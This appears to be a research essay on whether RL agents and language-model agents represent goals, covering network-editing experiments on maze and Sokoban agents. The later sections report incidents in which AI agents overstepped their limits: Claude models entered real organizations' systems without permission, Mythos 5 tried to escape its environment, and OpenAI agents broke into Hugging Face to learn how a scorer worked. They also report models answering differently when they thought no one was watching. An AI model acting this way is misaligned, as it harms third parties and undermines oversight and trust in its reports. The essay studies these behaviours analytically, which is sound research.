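Packard and McGaugh could switch off a rat's hippocampus with lidocaine, but they could not write a new food location into it. With an artificial network, an experimenter can read and overwrite any internal number while the agent acts. If the network contains a record of where the agent is heading, editing that record should redirect the agent without any change to its surroundings. Researchers call this retargeting, and one team has tried it on an agent whose goal had misgeneralized.

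### Cheese in one corner

Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese anywhere inside a square region in that corner, using a larger region for each one. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

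This makes sense given how little an agent has to learn. If the cheese can be anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, an agent can go to that region by default, turn towards the cheese only when it is close, and still earn almost the full reward on every training level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a mouse that reliably went for the cheese even though the cheese was away from the corner in only about 10% of training levels, perhaps because in those levels it could be on the far side of the maze. The two teams used different mazes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the cheese's distance from the corner in training matters more than how often it is away from the corner.

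### When the mouse goes for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of the agent that Langosco's team had trained with the 5 × 5 region. Its network has about 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it has no memory. At each step, it takes in a 64 × 64 pixel image of the whole maze and either moves the mouse in one of four directions or leaves it in place.

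They first recorded what the mouse did in 10,000 new mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so this agent misgeneralizes in only a minority of cases.

Three distances helped to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The greater each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to get the cheese. A logistic regression on the three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese.

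An efficient cheese-seeker's choice should depend on the number of steps to the cheese, because later rewards count for less, but not on the straight-line distance. Yet the straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, as one would expect of a cue.

The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is thin. This distance is closely correlated with the number of steps to the cheese (0.886), and leaving it out of the analysis lowers the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 13 networks, trained with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. More steps to the cheese made the mouse less likely to pursue it in all 13, but the straight-line effect was zero in three and reversed in one. They say they are more cautious about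 the straight-line effect than about the effect of the number of steps.

The cheese's distance from the corner matters much more, and without it the accuracy drops to 75.9%. This fits an agent that goes to the old region by default and turns aside for cheese that is not too far out of its way. The networks trained with the smallest regions, 1 × 1 and 2 × 2, never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Tinbergen's wasps were similar in one respect. Displaced pine cones misled them only within a metre or two of the nest, and something else brought them that close.

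Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals, depending on context. Alex Turner supervised the project, and his and Pope's shard theory predicts this kind of agent. But a mouse with a default heading and a response to nearby cheese would produce the same statistics.

### Editing the signal

A convolutional layer produces channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the picture, so a number near the top left mostly reflects what is near the top left of the maze. About halfway through this network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. Mini and colleagues examined these channels by eye and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese when it moved.

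To find out whether these channels affect the mouse's choices, they ran the network on one maze, saved the 11 grids, and swapped them in while the network processed a second maze. Everything else still came from the second maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it was in the first maze.

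Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese had been elsewhere, and in 11% when it had been in the same place. We shouldn't expect the first figure to reach 100%, because the new location may lie along the same branch of the maze or be too far away to attract the mouse. The second figure is more of a problem because it should be zero.

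The result is weaker on a broader measure. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Inserting grids from mazes with the cheese in a random place gave an average change of 1.26%. Grids from mazes with the cheese in the same place gave 0.88%, about 70% as much. Swapping 11 other channels, chosen at random, gave 0.54% and 0.60%. The average includes many squares where the cheese's location hardly affects the best move, which would dilute a strong effect at a few junctions, but the channels evidently also carry information other than the cheese's location.

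Next, the team gave the network a false location for the cheese by setting one number in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5. They had tuned this value on a single maze. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. At other times it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they calculated

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_(t−1) | s_(t−1))]^(1/t)

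where a₀, a₁ and so on are the t moves of the direct route to the target square, and π(a | s) is the probability that the mouse makes move a at square s. There is only one such route, because the mazes have no loops. Taking the t-th root makes short and long routes comparable. The researchers removed the cheese and made each open square the target in turn. In 13 × 13 mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels by +1.0 each.

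The chance of completing a whole route is much lower than these numbers might suggest. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would go straight to the target about 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695 it would do so about 2.6% of the time. It may reach the target more often than that, because the measure doesn't count routes on which it hesitates or doubles back. The edits raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance from the route to the top-right corner, but the squares furthest from that route were still the hardest to steer the mouse to.

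Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits, which they did not find. The crudeness of the edit may also contribute. A 16 × 16 grid covers a board of 25 × 25 squares, so each number stands for an area about one and a half squares wide. Real cheese also produces a whole pattern of values that occurred during training, unlike a single spike.

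### A record of the cheese or a goal?

Mini and colleagues call what they found a goal representation. The channels carry the location of the intended target, and the edits show that this information affects where the mouse goes. But a network that steered towards cheese only as a response to a cue, without representing the outcome of getting there, would also have to compute where the cheese was, and changing that signal would redirect it too.

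It is therefore crucial whether a high value in channel 55 marks the mouse's destination or only the cheese, and the failed edits help answer this. When the team inserted grids from a maze where the cheese was far from the old region, the mouse kept heading towards the corner rather than the place marked by the signal, even though the signal was present in the network. The signal works more like a record of where the cheese was seen, which may or may not influence the mouse's next move.

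Another of their interventions supports this reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the mouse ran, the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. In many mazes this had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not strengthen the pursuit of cheese. This is what one would expect if the vector carries the information that there is cheese in a certain place, because the network already had that information.

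The mouse's routes are better evidence for a represented goal. The mouse had to follow corridors to reach the edited location, so somewhere in the later layers the network must combine the false location with the layout of the walls. This is part of what a represented goal requires, and it goes beyond the simplest kind of guided response, which would head straight for the location and get stuck at the first dead end. The experiment does not show whether the network also represents being at the cheese, in addition to the cheese's position and the way there.

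The network has no memory, which limits what any such record could do. It computes the cheese's location afresh from every picture, so if the cheese disappeared from the screen, the channels should stop recording its location at the next step. The mouse could not keep heading for the place where it had just seen cheese, and continuing in that way is one of the clearest signs of a represented goal in an animal.

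All of this concerns the cheese, which the designers wanted the mouse to pursue. The agent's failure was its preference for the top-right corner, and none of the 11 channels tracks that corner. The network may not need a record of it, because the corner is in the same part of the picture in every maze, and a fixed tendency to go up and right could be spread across the weights. In one maze that Mini and colleagues illustrate, the mouse did not reach the top-right corner and settled towards the bottom right instead.

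The closest they came to changing the wrong goal, the top-right corner, was with a "top-right vector". To compute it, they altered a maze so that a path led to its extreme top-right square, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, and they suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going there. But subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go, which is odd if the vector represents that priority. The vector may only encode that a path to the corner is open. Subtracting it in a maze without such a path would then change little, while adding it would give the mouse a cue to follow.

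### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Researchers have found more elaborate records in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box in a small warehouse onto a target square. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Most of this work is on a recurrent network called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. In the version studied most, three layers run three times for every move, and the network carries its internal state over to the next move. It is trained model-free and has no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves.

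Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, decoded this network's plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that each take the 32 numbers in one layer that correspond to one square of the board. One probe predicts whether the next box to leave that square will go up, down, left or right, or whether no box will leave it again. Another predicts from which side the player will next enter the square. Both did far better than probes given the picture of the board, so the network had already computed something about its future moves.

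The predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network revises them when the obvious route is blocked. They become more accurate if the experimenters make the player wait five steps before its first move.

A probe has a vector w_k for each possible answer k, and adding this vector to the network's state g at a square,

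g′ = g + w_k

pushes the network towards that answer. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. It normally took the short one. They then added the vector for "never" to squares on the short path, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. Depending on which layer they edited, the player solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases. Random vectors of similar size had this effect about 30% of the time. In another 200 levels, similar edits got the player to push a box along a longer route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

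In all these successes, the player still solved the level. The edits changed how it did so but not its apparent aim, as one would expect if the network used the plan as a means to an end.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on standard difficult levels. They used a more precise edit, which changes the network's state only as much as needed to raise the probe's output to a chosen level. The table shows how well each probe predicted the future and how often an edit changed the player's behaviour accordingly. The F1 score is high only if a probe detects most of the relevant cases and gives few false positives. The best case counts an edit as successful if it works for at least one of the alternatives tried.

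| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target will receive the next box | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

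The network's plan therefore seems to consist mainly of the boxes' routes. Edits tended to fail when they would have pushed a box to where it could no longer reach a target. When the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. On a nearly empty board, for instance, the player followed an imposed detour for four steps, then took a shorter path as soon as the editing stopped.

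This looks like an agent that keeps its goal when its plan is disrupted. But Taufeeque and colleagues point out that they edited only one square at a time, so traces of other plans elsewhere in the network may have steered the player back. The last row of the table is another reason for caution, because editing the next target, the closest thing listed to a goal, had almost no effect. The network may not store its next target separately, or the probe may have found only a by-product of the plan.

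They also decoded a plan from a feedforward network without memory, predicting box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. This network recomputes its plan from each image. So Mini and colleagues' mouse could in principle represent a goal despite having no memory, but it could not retain that goal after the target disappeared.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the recurrent network, describes how to read the plan without probes. The researchers found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store future moves. A high value at a square in one of these channels typically means that a box on that square will move in the channel's direction. When the researchers wiped what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels that the network solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by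 only 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference.

They could also trace how the network builds its plan. Certain weights copy a high value from one square to the next in the direction of movement, which amounts to a prediction of where a push will leave the box. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it so that another can replace it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Making these weights 1.4 times as large enabled a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

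It is less clear whether this counts as the search that mesa-optimization requires. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a record of how good each candidate plan was and did not find one, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate complete plans and choose the best. Suppressing weaker routes is a way of choosing between plans, but it need not involve predicting how much reward each would bring.

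A represented goal requires less than this, and the Sokoban networks come much closer to having one than the mouse does. They have an internal state that includes where the boxes should end up, which combines with the level's layout to select moves. This shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce such a state. But the networks are solving the puzzle their training rewarded them for solving, so they don't show that any misgeneralizing agent has one.

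The 2025 study also found a few channels that mainly mark the targets' positions. An experimenter could write a false target into these channels and see whether the network builds a route to it. This would be the counterpart of editing channel 55, but the experimenter could also watch the plan change before the player moved.

### Classifying networks by their activations

Other researchers have tried to detect goal-directedness in general rather than a particular target. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers on the activations of networks that had learned from either sparse or dense loss functions. A sparse loss gives feedback rarely, for example only at the end of a task, while a dense loss gives it at nearly every step. Xu and Rivera assumed that sparsity corresponds to goal-directedness, so their classifiers would classify a network as goal-directed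 if its activations resembled those of the sparsely trained networks.

The mouse and the CoinRun agent show why this is risky. Both received a reward only when they reached the cheese or the coin, so a perfect classifier would presumably label them goal-directed because of that training. But agents trained this way may still be relying on cues.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks may implement the same goal in different ways. This is a serious problem for a classifier that has to work on networks it was not trained on, but less serious for a study of one network. It may also be less severe than they suggest, since the 2025 Sokoban study found path channels and the weights that extend them in four other independently trained networks with the same architecture.

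They also object that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. They imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. Its internal state alone would not determine which of the two was its goal. The same problem affects the 11 channels. The mazes contained only walls, the mouse and the cheese, so the channels may respond to cheese, to its colour, or to any small object that isn't a mouse. To find out, researchers would have to run dummy experiments like those on the yellow gem and measure which objects activate the channels.

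A similar combination would be useful for newer work on misgeneralizing agents. Brown and Young predict their maze agents' choices from ten hidden numbers, which they calculate by simulating each agent's training. An experimenter could look for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to one of these numbers, such as the value of red, subtract it, and test whether the agent's choices shift as Brown and Young's model predicts. If they did, the numbers would describe something real in the network, but they would still be values of features rather than a record of an outcome.

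### What an edit would have to show

The corner is a poor subject for such an experiment because it never moves. A record of its position would be the same in every maze, so an experimenter would have no variation to use in looking for it. The dish that usually held the cheese during training in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second maze would be a better choice. Suppose an agent with memory has learned to go to the dish even when the cheese is visibly somewhere else. To show that reaching the dish is its represented goal, the experimenter would have to rule out several simpler explanations.

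She should first put two dishes in the maze. An internal state that only registers dishes will respond to both, but a record of the agent's destination should depend on which dish the agent is about to choose, well before the two routes separate. If she then edits this record to indicate the other dish, the agent should switch to the route to that dish, even if the route at first leads away from it. She also needs to test random edits of the same size as a control, because in some of Bush and colleagues' tests such edits had the desired effect about a third of the time.

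The record might still be a plan, a list of moves with no separate goal behind it. The experimenter could test this by editing the record once, waiting until the agent sets off for the second dish, and then blocking its path. If she has changed only the plan, the agent may well go back to the first dish once the plan fails, as the Sokoban player went back to a better route. If she has changed the goal, and the agent's memory preserves the change, the agent should look for another way to the second dish. She could also cover both dishes after the agent sets off to test whether it needs to see them.

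Even an agent that passed all these tests might have the intended goal and a false belief. It may want the cheese and expect to find it on the dish because it was nearly always there. The experimenter can test this by checking where the network records the cheese as being. If the agent wrongly believes the cheese is on the dish, the network's signal for cheese should appear at the dish's location, and removing that signal should make the agent stop going to the dish. If the network correctly records the cheese on the other side of the maze and uses that information in other tasks, but still sends the agent to the empty dish, a false belief about where the cheese is cannot be the reason.

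## Language-model agents and reports of incidents

Researchers can ask a language model what it believes and what it is trying to do, which they cannot do with a maze agent. A language model first learns to predict text, and most current models are then trained further with reinforcement learning. When a model works as an agent, a program gives it written instructions, carries out the actions it chooses, and returns the results as text. The instructions usually state the goal, and many models write out their reasoning before they act.

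Instructions make goal misgeneralization harder to recognize because they rarely state every limit the designers take for granted. Suppose a model was rewarded in training for finishing tasks, and finishing almost never required it to overstep an unstated limit. When a new task does require this, the model may overstep the limit to finish. If asked, it would answer that its goal was to complete the task, which would be true but would leave out that it overstepped the limit.

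### Stated goals as evidence

A model's text can influence its behavior as well as report on its state, because the text becomes part of the input for its next step. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems without permission during security tests. One model had stopped after recognizing that it had reached a real company. When researchers restarted it from that moment, it backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of reruns. It always did so when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement said that the situation was simulated. Editing a human-readable sentence in an agent's reasoning can therefore redirect the agent, much as editing channel 55 redirected the mouse.

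But the researchers wrote these words, so the reruns show only that written reasoning can control what a model does. In another model, Claude Mythos 5, the written reasoning did not match the behavior. At one decision point, stronger signs that its surroundings were real raised the share of reruns in which it said they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way.

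The model's answers also depended on their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. The evidence about harm was the same in both cases.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It now says that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. A model trained on many people's explanations of their actions could produce a plausible explanation for an action that had a different cause. A stated goal is still useful evidence, because it implies predictions about what the model will do when circumstances change, and an experimenter can test these by changing the circumstances.

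### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave a model a goal and compared its actions with its internal states. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, is a fairly small one from 2025 that newer models far surpass. It was shown a whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. It attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with six densities of wall.

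A move counted as right if it was on a shortest route. The model made the right move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on grids without inner walls, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% of its moves were right.

Arghal and colleagues then mirrored, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. The swap resembles starting a rat from the opposite arm, but if the starts and goals were already scattered at random, the result is weaker evidence than it looks that the model wasn't just favoring one direction. A model that was better at going right than left would do worse on some mirrored grids and better on others, so its average would hardly change. The high accuracy on small grids is better evidence that the model didn't always head the same way.

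In another version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. However, only 2.8% of its moves were wrong, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance, perhaps half in an open grid.

A better test used a grid with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no preference. It reached the goal slightly less often with the key present than without it (71.4% against 75.5%), but with only about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

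This resembles the behavior of the agent that collected surplus keys in Keys and Chests. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt also included a long explanation of how keys open doors and an example with both. The model may have taken this as a hint that keys mattered, much as Gopher may have learned from its examples that a dialogue opens with a question. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep the prompt's rules but call the key a "brick". The model should then stop making the detour if it was relying on what it learned about keys in training, but continue if it was following the hint.

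The researchers had also tried grids in which fog hid the squares the model had not yet seen. Both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model at the time, backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning was mostly about its current position and almost never took its earlier moves into account. The main experiments therefore showed the model the whole grid. This makes them easier to interpret, but they do not test whether the model can pursue a target it cannot see.

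### Judging moves by the model's own map

An agent that has the goal may, like Wei Dai's imaginary robot, go wrong because of a false belief, in this case about where it is or where the goal is. A purely behavioural test treats every wrong turn as evidence that the agent lacks the goal. An investigator who knows what the agent believes can check whether its move was sensible given that belief. This distinguishes a false belief from a missing goal, which behaviour alone often can't do.

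To find out what the model's activations encoded about the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network as a probe. Given the activations at the end of the prompt and the coordinates of a square, the probe predicted what was on that square. It was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. The decoded maps often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal or the agent, and they missed many walls. Even on the largest grids, though, the most likely positions for the goal and the agent were each, on average, less than two steps from the true ones.

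The accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned but before it gave its move. Arghal and colleagues think the model had by then shifted from the layout of the grid to its next action.

They then worked out the best moves on each map decoded before reasoning and compared them with what the model did.

| Grid size | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
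|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

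But the model's moves fit the true grid better than the decoded map, on average 86.9% of the time against 82.5%. On grids without inner walls, the model never made a wrong move, yet 5.4% of its moves were wrong on the decoded map, so the map must have misrepresented whatever the model was relying on there.

The moves that were right on one map and wrong on the other are the most informative. Arghal and colleagues also report that, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the true grid for 7 × 7 grids and 61.1% for 15 × 15 grids. On the small grids, therefore, about 8.6% of all moves were right only on the true grid (86.6% of 9.9%) and about 1.3% were right only on the decoded map (48.3% of 2.7%). On the largest grids, both figures are about 13%. There the decoded map predicted the model's moves about as well as the true grid did, which suggests that the map captured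 some of the model's own mistakes.

Some wrong moves will look right by chance even on a wrong map. To measure this, the researchers could take the true grid, shift the agent and the goal by the same distances as in the decoded maps but in random directions, and count how many of the mistaken moves would be right on the shifted grids. If clearly more of them are right on the decoded maps, those maps contain information about what the model believed. The same control would help with another result. The decoded maps fitted the moves better than the true grid did when the researchers allowed for three, five or ten likely positions of the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also increases the number of moves that are right for at least one of them.

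### Plans that are easy to read and hard to edit

Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the model's next ten moves from its activations. They decoded all ten at once so that the decoder could not base later predictions on earlier ones. Their best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterward. Longer plans were decoded more accurately before reasoning than after it. Before reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%.

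Random guessing would get five moves right only about 0.1% of the time, but someone who knew only the rough direction of the goal would also do much better than that, because routes through a grid often continue in a straight line. On the other hand, the decoder missed the model's move a third of the time, even though the model has usually settled on that move by the end of its reasoning, so it probably missed parts of longer plans too. The activations contain some information about later moves, but this result is much weaker evidence of a plan than the connected routes found in the Sokoban networks.

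The Sokoban researchers could also change the player's route by editing its plan. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar by copying activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. The move changed only when they replaced the activations in all the layers together, and only at the grid's symbols or just before the model's answer.

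Replacing every layer at the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer is close to overwriting the answer. Neither edit isolates a record of the goal. The failed edits also included the positions from which the researchers had decoded the maps. The model still has access to the text of the grid, so it may never use the less precise copy that the probe finds at the end of the prompt. The information may also be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues think. The claim that the decoded map is the model's belief remains a hypothesis until an edit to the map changes the model's moves in the expected way.

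### Motives in the incident reports

Investigators of real incidents have to attribute motives without a grid in which they can calculate the best move. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 700 OpenAI agents that took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, inferred from the agents' messages and written reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer would judge them, rather than to steal answers.

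Part of the evidence comes from an AI system that classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' work. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the classification closely. It adds that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that many agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help them.

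To interpret what the agents did, we need to know what they believed. Early on, they found a way to produce the correct answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers. Most of their effort was therefore unnecessary, but given what they believed, it served the goal of passing the test. They kept working after they had the answers, so they were evidently not just trying to find them.

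Some agents risked failing their own task to gain information for the others. Several of them had concluded that their own chances were already close to zero, so they had little to lose, and their choice doesn't establish that they wanted to help the group more than to pass. To test this, an experimenter would have to offer the same choice to agents that still expected to pass.

Anthropic inferred that its models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, willing to take harmful actions to complete them. It found no sign that they had goals beyond those tasks. It based these conclusions on the models' reasoning, their answers to follow-up questions, tools for interpreting their activations, and reruns from edited transcripts.

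### A routine of persistence or a goal?

"Recklessly" describes how the models behaved, and at least two mechanisms could produce such behaviour. A model may have learned in training to respond to any setback by trying something else, without representing the finished task. Or it may represent the finished task and choose actions to complete it, with too little regard for anything else.

Several of Anthropic's reruns resemble the earlier experiments on animals and maze agents. When researchers told Mythos 5 unambiguously that its target was a live system on the public internet, it never continued on its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Another model, shown only clear evidence that its surroundings were real, left the real targets alone and always began to search for simulated ones. If a rat took a new route to the same end when the old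 one was closed, that would be evidence for a represented goal.

The evidence is weaker in a language model, because its instructions normally stay in its input. The task description could therefore act as a cue that steers each new attempt, without any further record of the goal. An experimenter could test this by removing the description, and any notes that repeat it, after the model has started work. If the model still worked towards the right outcome, it would have to rely on something else, although it might reconstruct the task from its own earlier actions.

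Other reruns support the explanation that the model was following a routine. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, in 45% with two turns, and in 40% with three. Without the reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls the decline over successive turns a momentum effect. The reminder was still true after three turns, so a model that had taken staying in scope as part of its goal should have kept to it.

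However, the intervening turns also showed the model carrying on after the reminder, which could suggest that someone had already considered the limit and decided that it did not apply. A model trained to continue text may also tend to stay in character, and the character in this text ignores reminders. Replacing the three turns of forbidden activity after the reminder with three turns of harmless work would show whether distance alone weakens the reminder.

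Giving one model a way to quit made a large difference to its behavior. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had lost its original target and told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in its environment had made the task impossible. It gave up within four turns in every rerun. This counts against a goal of completing the task whatever happens, though even a person determined to finish might give up once the task seemed impossible. It also shows how much persistence can depend on the setup, since an agent that must act at every turn and cannot stop will keep doing something regardless of its goals. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the run going.

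The routine and the goal may both affect what these models do, just as the goose's egg-rolling had two parts under different control. Something that represents the task may select the means, while a learned tendency to continue, which responds mainly to recent text, may determine whether the model stops. This would explain how Mythos 5 could find inventive new routes and yet stop applying a limit within three turns.

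Experiments that could distinguish a response to cues from the pursuit of a represented goal are easier to run on a language model than on a wasp. Halfway through a task, the experimenter could give the model the result it was looking for and credible confirmation that it had passed. A model pursuing the goal of passing should stop, whereas one responding to unfinished steps in the transcript might continue. The experimenter could also devalue the goal by stating a fact, for example that the organizers have discarded the test. These experiments all need a clearly marked way for the model to stop, and a control message that is equally surprising but irrelevant.

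It is also unclear whether the incidents involve goal misgeneralization at all. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks sometimes rewarded models for overstepping boundaries, in which case the reward was partly at fault. It also points out that much of its training takes place in simulations, which may have biased its models towards concluding that they are in one. Since that conclusion was correct in training but wrong in the incidents, part of what failed to generalize may have been a belief rather than a goal.

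Anthropic found that training could reduce the problem. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it with more tasks designed to teach boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. An automated grader gave this version an average of about 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Like the misplaced coins in CoinRun, such tasks separate two things that usually go together, in this case finishing and behaving acceptably. The improvement again does not show which mechanism changed.

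### Changing the wording, the tools and the setting

If an unintended tendency comes from a stable goal, it should survive changes that are irrelevant to that goal. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested this in a scenario where an AI system could engage in insider trading. The experimenters varied seven features, including the names of the company, manager and tools, the formatting and the wording, but kept the decision and its trade-offs the same. The rate at which one model, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, broke the rules varied by 71.3 percentage points between versions. Changes to the wording and the tool names caused the largest shifts, of 55 to 61 points.

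Across the four models that engaged with the scenario, changing the wording had a strong effect (Cramér's V above 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1), while changing the tool names had a fairly weak one (between 0.11 and 0.16). A feature that strongly affects one model may therefore have little effect on others, as with the maze agents that relied on different colour channels. The effects also tended to grow with the amount of text changed, so wording may have had the largest effect partly because rewording changes the most text.

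The kind of behaviour can be more stable than its frequency. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), small language models worked in simulated public services without a fixed task. In 80 pilot runs with reworded prompts, each model kept its general pattern, such as producing file after file or rereading existing ones. But one model went from probing the boundaries of its environment in 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run to doing so in 0.0 to 0.1, so the reworded runs alone would have given little reason to suspect this tendency.

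Wording does not always matter this much. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured models' preferences between countries. Rewording the questions had a significant effect in 10% of comparisons, while changing the context in which the model was supposedly deployed had one in 37%.

Changes of setting also had large effects in Anthropic's simulations. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs of a security exercise that had no permitted solution. In software and data tasks that it could not complete within its permitted environment, it tried to get out in 59% of runs. It never attacked in a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident. The rates for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were 27%, 70% and 0%, so it behaved better than Mythos 5 in the first test and worse in the second. The percentages are not directly comparable across tests, because the tests counted different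 things and an automated auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour in the security exercise. But the reversal between the two models is hard to explain if they differ only in the strength of a single tendency to overstep limits.

None of this rules out a represented goal. A change of wording can alter what a model believes about its situation, including whether it has permission, and a model with a fixed goal should then act differently. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company's system that it knew was real, and in reruns it acted against the system about 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (67%), but a notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. This pattern fits a model with the goal of finishing its task by permitted means that had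 wrongly assumed it had permission, but it also fits a learned response to prohibitions. An experimenter could test between these explanations by leaving out any prohibition and giving the model facts from which it would have to work out that nobody had authorized the attack.
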